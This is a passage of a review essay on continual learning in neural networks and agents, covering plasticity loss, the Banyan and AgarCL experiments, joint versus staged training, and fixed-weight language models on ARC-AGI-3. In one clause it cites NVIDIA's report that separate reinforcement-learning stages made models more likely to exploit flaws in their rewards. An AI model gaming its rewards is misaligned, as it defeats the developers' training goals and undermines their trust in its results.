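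The speed of change also affects how much plasticity a network loses. In most earlier experiments, each task abruptly replaced the one before. In *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?*, Liu and Mou (2026) blended each task into the next, for example by slowly raising the share of training examples from the new one, and this substantially reduced the loss of plasticity. They explain that after a small change, good weights for the old task are still close to good weights for the new one, so training can follow the solution as it moves. A sudden change may leave the network stuck with a poor solution.

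Liu and Mou argue that real changes are often gradual, as when a word acquires a new meaning while people still use the old one. But gradual change does not fully protect networks, since very small ones still got worse when Dohare and colleagues tested them on a problem whose inputs changed slowly, one element at a time.

A network can lose plasticity even when its tasks don't change. When Dohare and colleagues kept the floor's friction constant, PPO improved for about three million steps and then collapsed, and after 20 million steps the robot failed every attempt. A reinforcement learning agent's experience changes with its behaviour, even in a fixed world, but Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues also found evidence of plasticity loss in language models trained on an unchanging mix of languages. Part of the problem therefore comes from training for a very long time, and an agent that never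 stops learning would face it even if its tasks stayed the same.

### Early training can leave a lasting mark

What a network learns first can also reduce its later accuracy on new data, long before it loses the ability to learn. Ash and Adams (2019), in *On Warm-Starting Neural Network Training*, trained one image classifier on half of a collection of photographs and then on the whole collection (a "warm start"), and another on the whole collection from the beginning. Both learned the training images perfectly, but the warm-started network classified 74.4 per cent of new images correctly and the other 78.0 per cent. On a harder collection with 100 kinds of object, the scores were 35.0 and 41.4 per cent.

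Ash and Adams trained a network on a random half of the images and then on all of them, so the kind of image never changed. The network did worse than one trained on all the images from the start because it had begun with less data, and even a few passes through the half were enough to cause this. They found training settings that closed the gap, but training with them took about as long as starting again. With those settings, the network ended up far from its starting weights and seemed to have discarded most of what it had learned.

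They also proposed a quick fix, called shrink and perturb. Before each new round of training, it moves every weight θ towards zero and adds a little random noise:

$$\theta \leftarrow \lambda\,\theta + \text{noise},\qquad 0<\lambda<1$$

According to *When Does Re-initialization Work?* (2022), this method did better than retraining from scratch when data arrived in stages. Dohare and colleagues later found that it also preserved plasticity, though this depended on adding the right amount of noise.

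Igl, Farquhar and colleagues (2020), in *Transient Non-Stationarity and Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, showed that the damage can be permanent. They trained image classifiers for 2,500 passes through the data and altered the data only during the first 1,000. One network began with a few images and gradually received more. Others began with wrong labels, which the researchers gradually corrected. Even after 1,500 passes through the complete, correct data, these networks all did significantly worse on new images than one trained on that data throughout. Their performance on the training images was almost unaffected.

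Igl and colleagues' proposed explanation is that networks reuse old features (the aspects of an image they have learned to detect) instead of learning better ones. They tested this by varying how useful the early training was. Features that supported only about 30 per cent accuracy on the final task did little harm, presumably because the network replaced them. Features that supported about 60 per cent did much more harm, because they were useful enough to keep but not good enough to generalise well. A sequence of related tasks may therefore do more of this kind of harm than a sequence of unrelated ones.

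Their remedy is to periodically train a new network to imitate the old one, then continue training the new network in its place. The new network learns the old one's behaviour without going through the same sequence of early data. This improved performance on unseen levels of several video games. The XLand and AdA agents, the most successful agents trained on changing tasks, also benefited from this technique, so part of their success came from reducing the effects of change on any one network.

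### Banyan: variety and shift in one experiment

Most of these studies change the tasks without controlling how varied they are. Seth and colleagues built Banyan, their simulated world of recipes, to control both how tasks change and how varied they are. They can separately change a task's layout (the walls and starting positions on a six-by-six grid), its topology (the structure of the recipe, such as "combine two objects, then combine the result with a third") and its object assignment (which objects fill the places in that structure).

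The agent sees the grid and the goal object but not the recipe. The rules for what each pair of objects produces stay the same, so the agent can learn them over time. Recipes have up to six levels, and each distribution also includes simpler recipes taken from the longer ones, so the agent can progress from easy recipes to hard ones.

Seth and colleagues measure forward transfer by the transfer gap, the change in success rate when the agent moves from one task distribution to the next:

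$$\Delta_i = S_{\text{start}}(d_i)-S_{\text{end}}(d_{i-1})$$

An agent that finishes one distribution at 0.8 and starts the next at 0.3 has a transfer gap of −0.5. They measure backward transfer by how success on distribution i changes between the end of training on it and the end of training on a later distribution k:

$$B=S_i(\text{after }k)-S_i(\text{after }i)$$

Here Sᵢ is the success rate on distribution i. If the agent's success on the first distribution falls from 0.8 to 0.6 while it trains on the second, B is −0.2.

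In the experiments with a single shift, agents trained for 100 million steps on one distribution and then 100 million on another. The researchers varied one part of the task at a time. The first distribution contained 1 to 10,000 layouts, 1 to 10,000 object assignments, or 1 to 256 topologies, and the second always contained new ones. More variety in the first distribution brought the transfer gap closer to zero for all three parts, with two learning algorithms.

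Adding layouts or object assignments had no visible effect on backward transfer, but adding topologies clearly improved it. Seth and colleagues suggest that an agent can use the same order of steps when only the walls or objects change, whereas each topology requires its own order and so teaches the agent more. Backward transfer improved with 256 topologies but not with 10,000 layouts, which is good evidence that the kind of variety matters as well as the amount.

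### Nine shifts in a row

In the longer experiment, agents trained on ten distributions in turn, spending 100 million steps on each. Each distribution had n new layouts and n new topologies for its longest recipes, which gave n² combinations. With n = 16, the agent kept getting better at learning, and its success at the end of each distribution rose from about 0.69 on the first to 0.94 on the tenth. Agents trained with larger n ended with lower success.

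| Layouts and topologies in each distribution (n of each) | Combinations | Success at the end of the tenth distribution |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 256 | 0.94 |
| 32 | 1,024 | 0.89 |
| 64 | 4,096 | 0.87 |
| 128 | 16,384 | 0.83 |
| 256 | 65,536 | 0.81 |

With n = 256, the agent began each new distribution at about the level it had reached on the previous one, but then barely improved. Its success at the end of training was 0.79 on the third distribution and 0.81 on the tenth. Its success on the first distribution rose from about 0.77 to 0.93, although it never trained on those tasks again.

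Seth and colleagues tried several ways to remove this plateau. Continual backpropagation didn't help, nor did replay, in which the agent went back to an earlier distribution for a while after each new one. When each distribution had its own output layer, success fell to about 0.1 at every shift before recovering, and the improvement on old tasks disappeared. Larger networks and a transformer still reached a plateau.

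The same pattern appeared in Kinetix, the simulated world of shapes and motors. With 256 levels in each distribution, agents kept improving from one distribution to the next but lost much of their skill on the first. With 65,536 levels, they plateaued on new distributions but ended up better at the first than when they had finished training on it.

Seth and colleagues conclude that an agent trained on highly varied tasks keeps getting better at what all the distributions have in common, but stops learning what is specific to each new one. They suspect a form of primacy bias, in which the features an agent learns first influence everything it learns later, but they have not tested this directly. Igl and colleagues gave a similar explanation for their image classifiers. Primacy bias would also explain why the agent ended up better at the first distribution than at the tenth, which it had just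 practised.

### What the plateau means for generality

The agent trained with n = 16 ended with the highest score, but it isn't necessarily the most general, because each agent was scored on its own tenth distribution. That distribution has 256 combinations when n is 16 and 65,536 when n is 256. Training time was the same, so each combination also received far less practice when n was 256. Testing both agents on the same set of unfamiliar tasks would be a fairer measure of generality.

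Difficulty can't be the whole explanation, though. The n = 256 agent eventually reached 0.93 on the first distribution, so its network could handle that many tasks at once, but it did not do as well on the later distributions.

It is unclear whether the shifts caused the plateau, because Seth and colleagues do not report an agent trained for the full billion steps on a mixture of all ten distributions. If such an agent reached 0.93 on all of them, the order of training would be the cause. If it also stopped at about 0.81, the variety of distributions would be the more likely cause.

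The results support part of the variety claim, since agents trained on too few kinds of task did badly after a shift. They give less support to the never-stop claim. The n = 256 agent succeeded on roughly four-fifths of new tasks before it had trained on any of them, and another 100 million steps of learning added little. Seth and colleagues caution that they tested one remedy at a time, that their worlds are far from real settings, and that networks with trillions of parameters might behave differently.

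### A game that never resets

Unlike in Banyan, where researchers decide when the tasks change, in AgarCL the agent's own progress changes its situation. Mohamed, Nekhomiazh and colleagues (2026), in *The Cell Must Go On*, based this test on Agar.io, an online game in which a player controls a cell that grows by eating pellets and smaller cells. As the cell grows, it moves more slowly, sees more of the arena and loses mass faster. If a larger cell eats the player, the player returns as a small cell, but the rest of the arena carries on.

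Three standard algorithms each trained on the full game for 160 million frames, and none learned to play it well. Mohamed and colleagues then made the game easier by adding pellets and replacing them more often, and PPO learned a reasonable policy. When they froze its weights after 32 or 48 million steps, the agents at first did about as well as before, but their performance eventually collapsed.

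This is limited evidence that an agent must never stop learning. When the researchers halved the number of opponents from eight to four, the frozen policy didn't collapse. The rules of Agar.io also stay the same throughout, so a policy that had practised at every size and against every kind of opponent might not need to change. The experiment shows that these particular policies were inadequate when frozen, but it doesn't rule out an adequate fixed policy.

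With continued learning, PPO's performance in the easier game began to fall before 100 million frames. Adding shrink and perturb, continual backpropagation or another method of reviving inactive units prevented this fall. This suggests that loss of plasticity played a part, but results varied a lot between runs. None of these agents became strong players. Mohamed and colleagues think the main obstacles are exploration and working out which earlier actions led to a later reward.

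Meinert and colleagues make a similar point about the whole field. They list ten properties they want in an agent that learns throughout one uninterrupted life, including limited use of memory, long-range planning and the ability to learn without reward. Remembering old skills while staying able to learn is only one of the ten. They know of no published test in which one agent had them all, and they argue that success on separate tests doesn't show that the properties can work together.

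They present these properties as desirable, not as necessary for continual learning, and their list doesn't show that general ability depends on them. XLand's agent handled a wide range of unfamiliar games after training in short rounds that always reset. Their review does show that researchers have not yet built the kind of agent the never-stop claim describes, so nobody can compare it with the best fixed-weight agents.

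### Training on everything at once

Researchers usually compare a network that learns tasks in sequence with one that trains on all of them together, and they treat this joint training as the upper limit on performance. *Fixed Design Analysis of Regularization-Based Continual Learning* (2023) justifies this on the grounds that joint training uses strictly more information than any method that sees the tasks one at a time. *Continual Learning in Neural Networks* (2019) points out that the limit also depends on the network's size, because a small network may have to compromise between tasks even when it sees them all.

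Sequential training has often been much less accurate than joint training. Momeni and Liu (2025), in *Achieving Upper Bound Accuracy of Joint Training in Continual Learning*, report that methods built on large pretrained models can now match joint training when classifying text and images. Matching it gives no reason to prefer sequential training when all the data are available.

Besides preventing forgetting, joint training can help a network combine what it learns from different tasks. *Forgetting, plasticity, and co-observation* (2026) describes an experiment in which one task was to tell odd digits from even ones and another task had noisy images. The test combined the two by asking for odd or even in noisy images. Separate networks for each task forgot nothing and did better than a single network trained on the tasks in sequence, but a network trained on both tasks together did best.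 Training on the noisy images alongside the digits led it to learn features that worked for both. If general ability depends on combining skills in this way, training on tasks at separate times may make it harder to achieve.

### Exceptions to the ceiling

Someone who has all the data can present them in any order, including the best one, so having everything at once can never be a disadvantage. But this argument from information doesn't establish that joint training is best, because joint training in practice means shuffling the data, and a good sequence could beat a shuffled mix.

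*Is Multi-Task Learning an Upper Bound for Continual Learning?* (2022) argues that joint training does not necessarily set an upper limit on the performance of continual learning, because tasks can also interfere with each other when a network learns them together. Training on some tasks may change the weights in ways that harm performance on the others.

One of Dohare and colleagues' results is a possible exception. They trained a network on five kinds of object, then ten, and so on up to 100, keeping all the earlier images in the training data. At each stage, they compared it with a network trained from scratch on the same images. The first network was ahead initially but fell behind after 40 kinds, and by the end its accuracy was 5 per cent lower. With continual backpropagation, it did not fall behind.

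Starting with fewer kinds of object therefore helped for a while, but extra training may explain the early lead. The growing network trained for another 200 passes at every stage, so by the time it reached ten kinds it had already had more training than a new network would get. It also kept training on the old kinds, so this is an example of adding tasks rather than replacing one with another.

The clearest exceptions come from reinforcement learning. Training on a random mix of tasks is a kind of joint training, and it did much worse than a curriculum in XLand and on Kinetix's large levels. The argument from information doesn't apply in the same way because an agent generates its own data, and a curriculum can give it useful experience that the random mix would not.

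This limits the shift claim. When the useful data already exist, as with labelled images or recorded text, there is little evidence that a network needs to see them in a changing order, and changing the order can do lasting harm. When an agent must discover the data itself, a changing mix of tasks can help it learn tasks that it could not learn at first. Even then, adding new tasks to the old ones may work better than replacing them. In the two-weight example, an occasional return to task A is enough to stop the network from forgetting.

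Joint training can't include tasks that don't exist yet. Dohare and colleagues describe the most common solution, which is to train a new network from scratch on all the data, old and new. This may cost millions of dollars each time for a large language model, but it lets a developer keep up with a changing world without training any single network on a changing sequence of tasks.

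## Broad ability in language models whose weights are fixed after training

Current language models are the largest test of the hypothesis so far. Developers train them on far more varied material than any agent met in XLand or Kinetix. Their weights normally stay fixed after release, so they are also a direct test of the claim that a general agent must never stop learning.

The companies behind the strongest models publish few details of how they train them, but the chip company NVIDIA publishes more. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes how NVIDIA trained a language model with 550 billion parameters for long tasks, such as writing code and doing research.

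### How NVIDIA trained Nemotron 3 Ultra

In the first stage, pretraining, the model learned to predict the next token in 20 trillion tokens of text. The text fell into 19 broad categories, including web pages, code, mathematics, legal material and writing in 11 languages other than English. NVIDIA used a mix that favoured diversity for the first 15 trillion tokens and one that favoured quality for the last 5 trillion. Web text made up about 49 per cent of the first mix and 38 per cent of the second. The distribution therefore shifted once during pretraining, to different proportions of much the same material.

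During those last 5 trillion tokens, NVIDIA also cut the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights, to a hundredth of its peak. This schedule is designed for pretraining that ends, whereas Sutton and colleagues want an agent that can speed up its learning again whenever its world changes.

NVIDIA then trained Nemotron 3 Ultra on longer inputs until it could handle a million tokens at once. Next, NVIDIA trained it to imitate selected worked examples (supervised fine-tuning), then used reinforcement learning in many environments. Meanwhile, NVIDIA trained more than ten specialist models, each for its own field. In the last stage, the model generated its own attempts at tasks and was trained on the specialists' guidance for each token.

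| Stage | Variety | Shift from the stage before |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining, first 15 trillion tokens | 19 categories of text | None, as this is the start |
| Pretraining, last 5 trillion tokens | The same broad range | Towards higher-quality text |
| Long inputs | Text again | Towards much longer inputs |
| Supervised fine-tuning | Worked examples of many skills | From general text to demonstrations |
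| Reinforcement learning | Reasoning, code, tool use, safety and conversation, all together | From other people's text to the model's own attempts |
| Learning from specialists | More than ten fields | From rewards to token-by-token guidance |

Each training stage started from the previous stage's final weights, so the model kept learning until the last stage ended. Its tasks were varied throughout, and its training shifted a handful of times. We can't tell from its abilities alone which of these features were necessary.

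### What changes after release

NVIDIA publishes the finished weights as files that anyone can download, and these stay the same unless someone trains the model further. OpenAI keeps its weights private, but its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains how its models carry information forward in ChatGPT and its coding tool, Codex. The model's private reasoning stays in the conversation history, and when the history grows too long, the software replaces it with a summary. Both steps change the model's input without changing its weights.

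Cursor, which makes a coding assistant, has updated the weights of its Composer model from users' sessions as often as every five hours. But for most leading models, the weights change when the developer releases a new version.

A model with fixed weights can still handle some things that appeared after its training. OpenAI says GPT-5.6 Sol, its leading model in July 2026, beat a randomly generated challenge in Slay the Spire 2, a card game that came out after the model's training data ended. But the game is a sequel, so the training data may have included a good deal about the first game.

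### Broad scores on familiar kinds of test

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Its *GPT-6 Astra* shows the same model filling in a tax form, working on a circuit board, formatting a legal document and searching for a paediatrician. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) reports that the model scored 97.6 per cent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a mathematics test, and 72.6 per cent on OSWorld 2.0, which tests the use of ordinary computer programs. It scored 57.9 per cent on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests work through a command line, and 41.4 per cent on AutomationBench. Judged by its average over many tasks, GPT-6 Astra is a very general agent, but it does not yet meet a definition that requires adequate performance on nearly every task, even if only computer tasks are counted.

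Scores like these are also weak evidence about unfamiliar tasks, because developers often train models on similar questions. For Nemotron 3 Ultra, NVIDIA used software to write new questions with the same structure and difficulty as the practice questions that accompany many public tests. In one experiment, adding these questions to training raised a model's score on GPQA, a test of advanced science, from 30.8 to 41.9 per cent. NVIDIA kept the actual test questions out, but the model was still trained on the kind of question it would face.

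### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 is a better test of unfamiliar tasks. It is a collection of small video games that the non-profit ARC Prize launched in March 2026, with a hidden set that models cannot memorise. Zeng, Wang and colleagues explain in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* that the player receives a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and a list of allowed actions, but not the rules or the goal. The score compares the number of actions the player takes on each level with the number taken by first-time human players, and 100 per cent means finishing every level in no more actions than the human baseline.

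The best model at launch scored 0.51 per cent. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports scores of 0.43 and 0.18 per cent for two leading models of the time. Scores then rose quickly. The later figures below for GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude and Gemini come from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*.

| Model | Standard set-up | Set-up adapted to the developer's models |
|---|---|---|
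| Best model in March 2026 | 0.51% | |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* compares the model with about 500 members of the public. In the adapted set-up at maximum reasoning effort, GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the median successful player on 96 per cent of levels, and about half as many on average. Before the launch, ARC Prize had expected that people would still need fewer actions than models even once models could finish the games. The result is also relevant to Patel's complaint that current models lack the core of learning, because the model learned the rules of a new game from less experience than people needed.

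Developers could have trained their models on similar games between March and September, so the games in the hidden set may not have been entirely unfamiliar. ARC Prize adds that the games are deterministic, have closed-ended goals, and lack the complexity of the real world.

### The effect of keeping the model's reasoning

Both columns of scores are for the same GPT-6 Astra model, and they differ because the two set-ups retain different information. In the standard set-up, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The adapted set-up also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations.

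ARC Prize ran each set-up with six settings for how much the model reasons before it acts.

| Reasoning effort | Notes only | Reasoning preserved |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The well-known figures of 62.7 and 99.9 per cent come from different effort settings. At maximum effort, the two scores are 62.7 and 98.6 per cent. The effort setting hardly mattered when the software preserved the model's reasoning, but more effort usually helped a lot when it didn't, presumably because the model had to work out much of the game again at each move.

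OpenAI had seen the same thing with GPT-5.6 Sol. In the official set-up, the software discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. Keeping the reasoning and summarising the history raised the score on the public games from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent and cut the model's output to a sixth. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48 per cent on these games.

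Zeng and colleagues went further with Schema, software that has a model write each game's rules as a program, check the program against everything that has happened so far, and use it to plan. With Schema, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95.35 per cent on the public games. The score is somewhat inflated because they used more reasoning effort to rerun games that scored below 80, then kept the better result. But the model's weights stayed the same, and the reruns are unlikely to explain such a large improvement.

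These models could already learn the games, but in the standard set-up they lacked a good way to retain what they had learned. This is strong evidence that an agent does not need to update its weights when it meets a new task of this size. It is also good evidence that agents need continual learning in the broad sense, since a model that lost its earlier reasoning did far worse.

However, a player needs to remember little about each of these games. GPT-6 Astra's notes recorded things like the lengths of some sliding parts, the positions of the controls and the next three moves. Such notes fit easily into a model's input, but much of what a person learns in years of work might not.

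Updating weights during a test can also be useful without being necessary. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) describes an earlier competition in which the leading entries trained briefly on each puzzle's examples before answering it. The best scored 24 per cent on ARC-AGI-2, a set of static puzzles, for about 20 cents a puzzle. For a small, cheap model, brief training during the test may be the most practical way to adapt.

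### Whether these models are general

After the release of GPT-6 Astra, Jensen Huang, the head of NVIDIA, said that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said "I do think we're there." As the AGI Society points out, neither gave a definition or a test, and no test is generally accepted.

Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google argues that the first large language models were already general, as Musser describes in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*. Predicting the next word is a single task, like playing chess, but doing it well requires a great deal of knowledge about the world. A model that masters it can then attempt an open-ended range of other tasks. On this view, the early models were general even though they were not very good, unlike a pocket calculator, which is superhuman at a narrow task. Whether pretraining supports the claim that general agents need varied tasks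 depends on how tasks are distinguished. Pretraining involves only one task if tasks differ by form, but an enormous number if they differ by what the model must know to succeed.

Several researchers disagree. Joscha Bach tells Musser that a truly intelligent system would not need to read the entire internet. Ben Goertzel finds that GPT-6 Astra works faster than a person but lacks a creative spark. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) calls the model impressive but expects it to have many problems with open-ended tasks in the real world. He suspects it does best where a computer can check the answer. ARC Prize also declines to call GPT-6 Astra AGI.

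Bach objects to how much a system must read before it becomes capable, and Goertzel objects to its lack of originality. A system could have both faults and still perform adequately on a wide range of tasks. Marcus's objection matters more here, because an agent that often fails at ordinary work isn't performing adequately. Whether a system performs adequately depends on the tasks. GPT-6 Astra is a general agent by any ordinary standard for work that a person can finish at a computer in a few hours. These results are not evidence either way about household work.

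Within that range, the models are counterexamples to the claim that general ability arises only in an agent whose weights keep changing. They are much weaker evidence against the shift claim, because their training did shift.

### Training as a changing stream of data

Someone who accepts that these models are general can still argue that they became so by learning from a changing distribution. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm*, make this description exact. They show that, with suitable kinds of reinforcement learning, every stage of training can use the same loss:

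$$\mathcal{L}(\theta;q_t)=-\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim q_t}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big],\qquad q_t=\sum_s \lambda_{s,t}\,q_{s,t}$$

Here x is a prompt, y is the text that should follow it, and π_θ(y | x) is the probability the model assigns to y given x. Each q_{s,t} is a source of data, such as web pages, worked examples or the model's own successful answers, and λ_{s,t} is its share of the mix at time t. Ordinary staged training gives one source a share of 1 and the rest 0, then abruptly switches to another source.

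Even if the shares stay constant, the model's own answers change as it improves, so some shift is part of reinforcement learning. Starting with reinforcement learning would also be hard, because an untrained network, like the Kinetix agent that practised only Car-Ramp, would almost never earn a reward.

The same argument extends to successive versions of a model. NVIDIA had added 173 billion tokens of recent code to its training data since its previous model. A company can keep learning even though each of its models stops learning after training, like the agent in Kumar and colleagues' example that trains a new network every month.

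This fairly describes how the models came about, but it does not support the word "only". Almost any training with more than one stage would fit the description, so a successful model would count in its favour whether or not the changes between stages had helped. Experiments that alter the order of training are more informative.

### Mixing the stages

Song and colleagues trained small models of 124 million parameters using 20 billion tokens of general text, 510 million tokens of worked solutions to reasoning puzzles, and reinforcement learning on puzzles that combined the same steps in new ways. In the staged runs, the models went through these stages in that order. In the mixed runs, the researchers blended the worked solutions into the last part of pretraining on general text, and in many of these runs into the reinforcement learning too.

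After the same number of reinforcement learning updates, the best mixed runs solved more puzzles than the best staged run, including puzzles larger than any in training. Before reinforcement learning began, they also predicted general text about as well as a model that had seen no puzzles, whereas even the staged model that forgot least had become substantially worse at it.

A model trained in stages was ahead on the puzzles when reinforcement learning began but behind when it ended. Researchers who tested only after training on worked solutions, before reinforcement learning, would have preferred the model that later fell behind.

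When both methods had the same computing budget, staged training was more accurate at intermediate budgets, and mixed training was more accurate at the smallest and largest. The researchers tried six staged configurations and a larger number of mixed ones, which gave mixed training more chances to produce a good result.

In another experiment, they trained versions of a 760-million-parameter model to solve mathematics problems by reinforcement learning, on data containing between 0 and 5 per cent general material. They then trained several of these models on coding in the same way. Models with at least 0.5 per cent general material started with lower coding accuracy than the staged model but finished higher on both coding tests, and the 5 per cent model did best. The less abrupt change left the models better able to learn something new, much as Liu and Mou found when they blended each task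 into the next.

Song and colleagues also varied the timing of general material while holding its average share at 0.5 per cent. The share stayed constant, rose, fell gradually to zero, or reached zero halfway through. XLand and DiCode lacked a control of this kind. No schedule was best at everything. Accuracy in mathematics was similar in all four cases. Stopping halfway led to better coding than a constant share, but the model lost more of its ability to predict general text.

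All of these models are tiny by current standards, and the mixed runs still changed their data over time. The results favour gentler shifts over abrupt ones, but they don't show that a model could do without shifts.

### Reinforcement learning on everything at once

NVIDIA has reached a similar view with much larger models. Its earlier models learned different skills in separate stages of reinforcement learning. *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025) reports that separate stages often damaged some of the model's existing abilities, while training on all the environments at once was more stable, gave better results overall, and made the model less likely to exploit flaws in the rewards. This is weaker evidence than a controlled experiment because the earlier models may have differed in other ways, but NVIDIA has a strong incentive to use whichever method works.

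*Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) explains that when a model trains on a single mix of environments, every update reflects all of them. NVIDIA still trained that model on software engineering in a separate stage, because those tasks take much longer to run and would have delayed the others. It also left learning from human preferences until later. By October, NVIDIA was combining human preferences with automatically checked tasks in one stage, according to *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026).

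NVIDIA measured the difficulty of each question in a set of finance tasks and used that to decide whether the model should imitate a worked answer or learn from its own attempts. Selecting tasks by difficulty in this way doesn't require changing the mix of tasks as the model improves.

Other developers have moved material earlier. *ZAYA1-8B Technical Report* (2026) cites research suggesting that long worked examples of reasoning are more valuable during pretraining, and that later fine-tuning can't make up for leaving them out. Its developer, Zyphra, included such examples in every phase. If that research is right, the model benefits from having harder material mixed in early, which is nearly the opposite of training on easy material first.

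*Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (2026) describes a case where an extra training stage did help. One model trained on examples of agents' work, in inputs of up to 256,000 tokens, before the usual long-input stage. After both stages, it did better on inputs of 64,000 tokens or more than a model that had skipped the extra stage. But it had also trained on 100 billion more tokens, and this extra data may explain more of the advantage than the order of the stages does.

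### How much variety the training needs

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) provides a cleaner comparison of variety. Its developers continued training one pretrained model on four different mixtures, using 10 billion tokens of each. Every mixture except pure code improved the model substantially, but only the one that balanced reasoning, mathematics and code improved it on every test. The quantity was the same each time, so the difference came from the content. But the model had already been trained on 1.2 trillion tokens of text, so the experiment can't show what would have happened if all its training had been narrow.

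Varied training data may help partly because it covers more of the material in the tests. Legal material still helped a smaller model that had already been trained on 14.9 trillion tokens of broad data. When NVIDIA added it to the training, the model's average score on more than a hundred legal tasks rose from 64.6 to 74.7 per cent.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) reports that Nemotron 3 Super was trained with reinforcement learning in 21 configurations of environments, and warns that agents trained in one type of environment tend to overfit to its rewards. That claim is plausible and agrees with the Banyan results, but it is only about a tendency.

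Taken together, these experiments give variety more support than shift. Narrowing the material hurts, while spreading it more evenly over time often helps.

### Models that cannot learn on the job

Others think the models were never general, because they cannot learn a job by doing it. The blog post *Continual Learning is not Continual Midtraining* predicts that if Anthropic collected successful sessions from its coding assistant and trained them into a new model every month, the result would be a very strong programmer that still could not fully take over anyone's job. Such training would improve the model's general knowledge of how things work, but its knowledge of its current situation would exist only in the temporary memory of the conversation. People keep improving both kinds of knowledge throughout their lives.

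This is a good objection to treating monthly versions as a substitute for individual learning. A new model trained on a million sessions may have no information about the project that one user left half finished. But the post reports no experiment, and it identifies the model's limited input as the obstacle. The ARC-AGI-3 results show that software can get around part of that limit by summarising or storing what has happened. According to Faisal, the winning paper in ARC Prize's 2026 competition, by Alexis Fox and co-authors, describes a system in which a model can use code to search a complete record of what it has seen and done. This is close to the idea in the essay *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?*

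David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton argue in their 2025 essay *Welcome to the Era of Experience* that learning from human data is approaching its limits. They think future agents should learn mainly from their own experience, in streams that last for months or years, with rewards that come from the effects of their actions. They accept that language models trained on human data have become very general, but doubt that imitation alone can take a model beyond human ability in most important fields. They therefore argue for continued learning as a route to superhuman ability, and largely concede that models can gain broad ability without it.

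It is also consistent with the results since then. Models like GPT-6 Astra learn from their own attempts during reinforcement learning, so their success is partly due to learning from experience. But they got that experience before release, in environments their developers had prepared, and did not need a lifelong stream of it.

The remaining disagreement is largely about which tasks an agent must handle to count as general. ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person can. Under that definition, learning is part of being general, and a model that learns a small game by using its own notes has shown some of that ability. A skill that takes a year to acquire is a much harder case. An assistant that can do any day's accounts, but in March repeats a mistake its employer corrected in January, is general across day-long tasks but not across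 the whole job.

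## Tests of language-model agents that keep learning

Learning after release can improve an agent's work on the tasks it practises, preserve or damage its existing skills, and make it more capable on tasks it has never practised. Only gains on unpractised tasks make the agent more general, so they are the most direct test of the hypothesis. For example, an assistant that wrote down its employer's correction to the accounts in January would get them right in March, but it might be no better at any other job.

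### Where an agent can store what it learns

Suppose an agent discovers that a company's database records some prices in cents and others in dollars. A developer can train the model on examples from the database, which changes the model's weights. The agent can also add a rule to its prompt, write a note to look up later, or save a program that converts the prices. Researchers call everything around the model the harness, including its prompt, memory and tools. Changing the harness is continual learning in the broad sense, but it leaves the weights fixed.

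Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Are Self-Evolving Agents Continual Learners?* why changing only the harness is appealing. Retraining a large model after every session costs too much, and training it on a few recent sessions can erode its general abilities. Adding a note to the harness costs little and can help from the next session onwards.

### Measuring the gain from experience

A high score doesn't show that an agent has learned anything, because a strong model may do well from the start. Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench*, therefore run each system twice on the same series of problems. In one run it keeps its experience, and in the other it starts every problem afresh. The normalised gain is

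$$\hat g=\frac{\bar r_{\text{kept}}-\bar r_{\text{fresh}}}{r_{\max}-\bar r_{\text{fresh}}}$$

where the r̄'s are the average scores in the two runs and r_max is the highest possible average. If an agent averages 0.4 when it starts afresh and 0.55 when it keeps its experience, and the maximum is 1, its gain is 0.25, a quarter of the available improvement. An agent that averages 0.8 in both runs has a higher score but a gain of zero.

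Wang, Kattakinda and Feizi (2026) point out in *Do Agent Optimizers Compound?* that most reported gains from methods for improving agents come from optimising once against a fixed benchmark. These gains don't show that an agent would keep improving as new tasks arrived.

The problems must also have something in common, or the agent has nothing to carry forward. In *AGENTCL*, Shu, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) designed series of tasks so that earlier solutions, evidence or procedures could be reused later, and compared them with ordinary series that didn't guarantee this. The ordinary series barely distinguished good memory designs from bad ones, so a test made up of unrelated problems may miss real differences in how well agents learn.

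### Learning one job

Asawa and colleagues wrote tasks in six fields: programming, radio monitoring, disease forecasting, database queries, poker and sales forecasting. In the database task, an agent answers 40 questions about an unfamiliar database with obscure table names. The agent can't work out the database's conventions from general knowledge, so it has to discover them. It may make up to 15 exploratory queries per question, and its score is the share of those queries it doesn't use. Halfway through, the tables get new names and some of what the agent has learned becomes wrong.

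The table shows some of the results, averaged over the six fields and five runs.

| How the agent kept its experience | Model | Normalised gain | Cost of a run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full history | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25.4% | $30 |
| Claude Code, a coding agent that condenses long histories | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 23.9% | $39 |
| Its own notes | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 18.2% | $32 |
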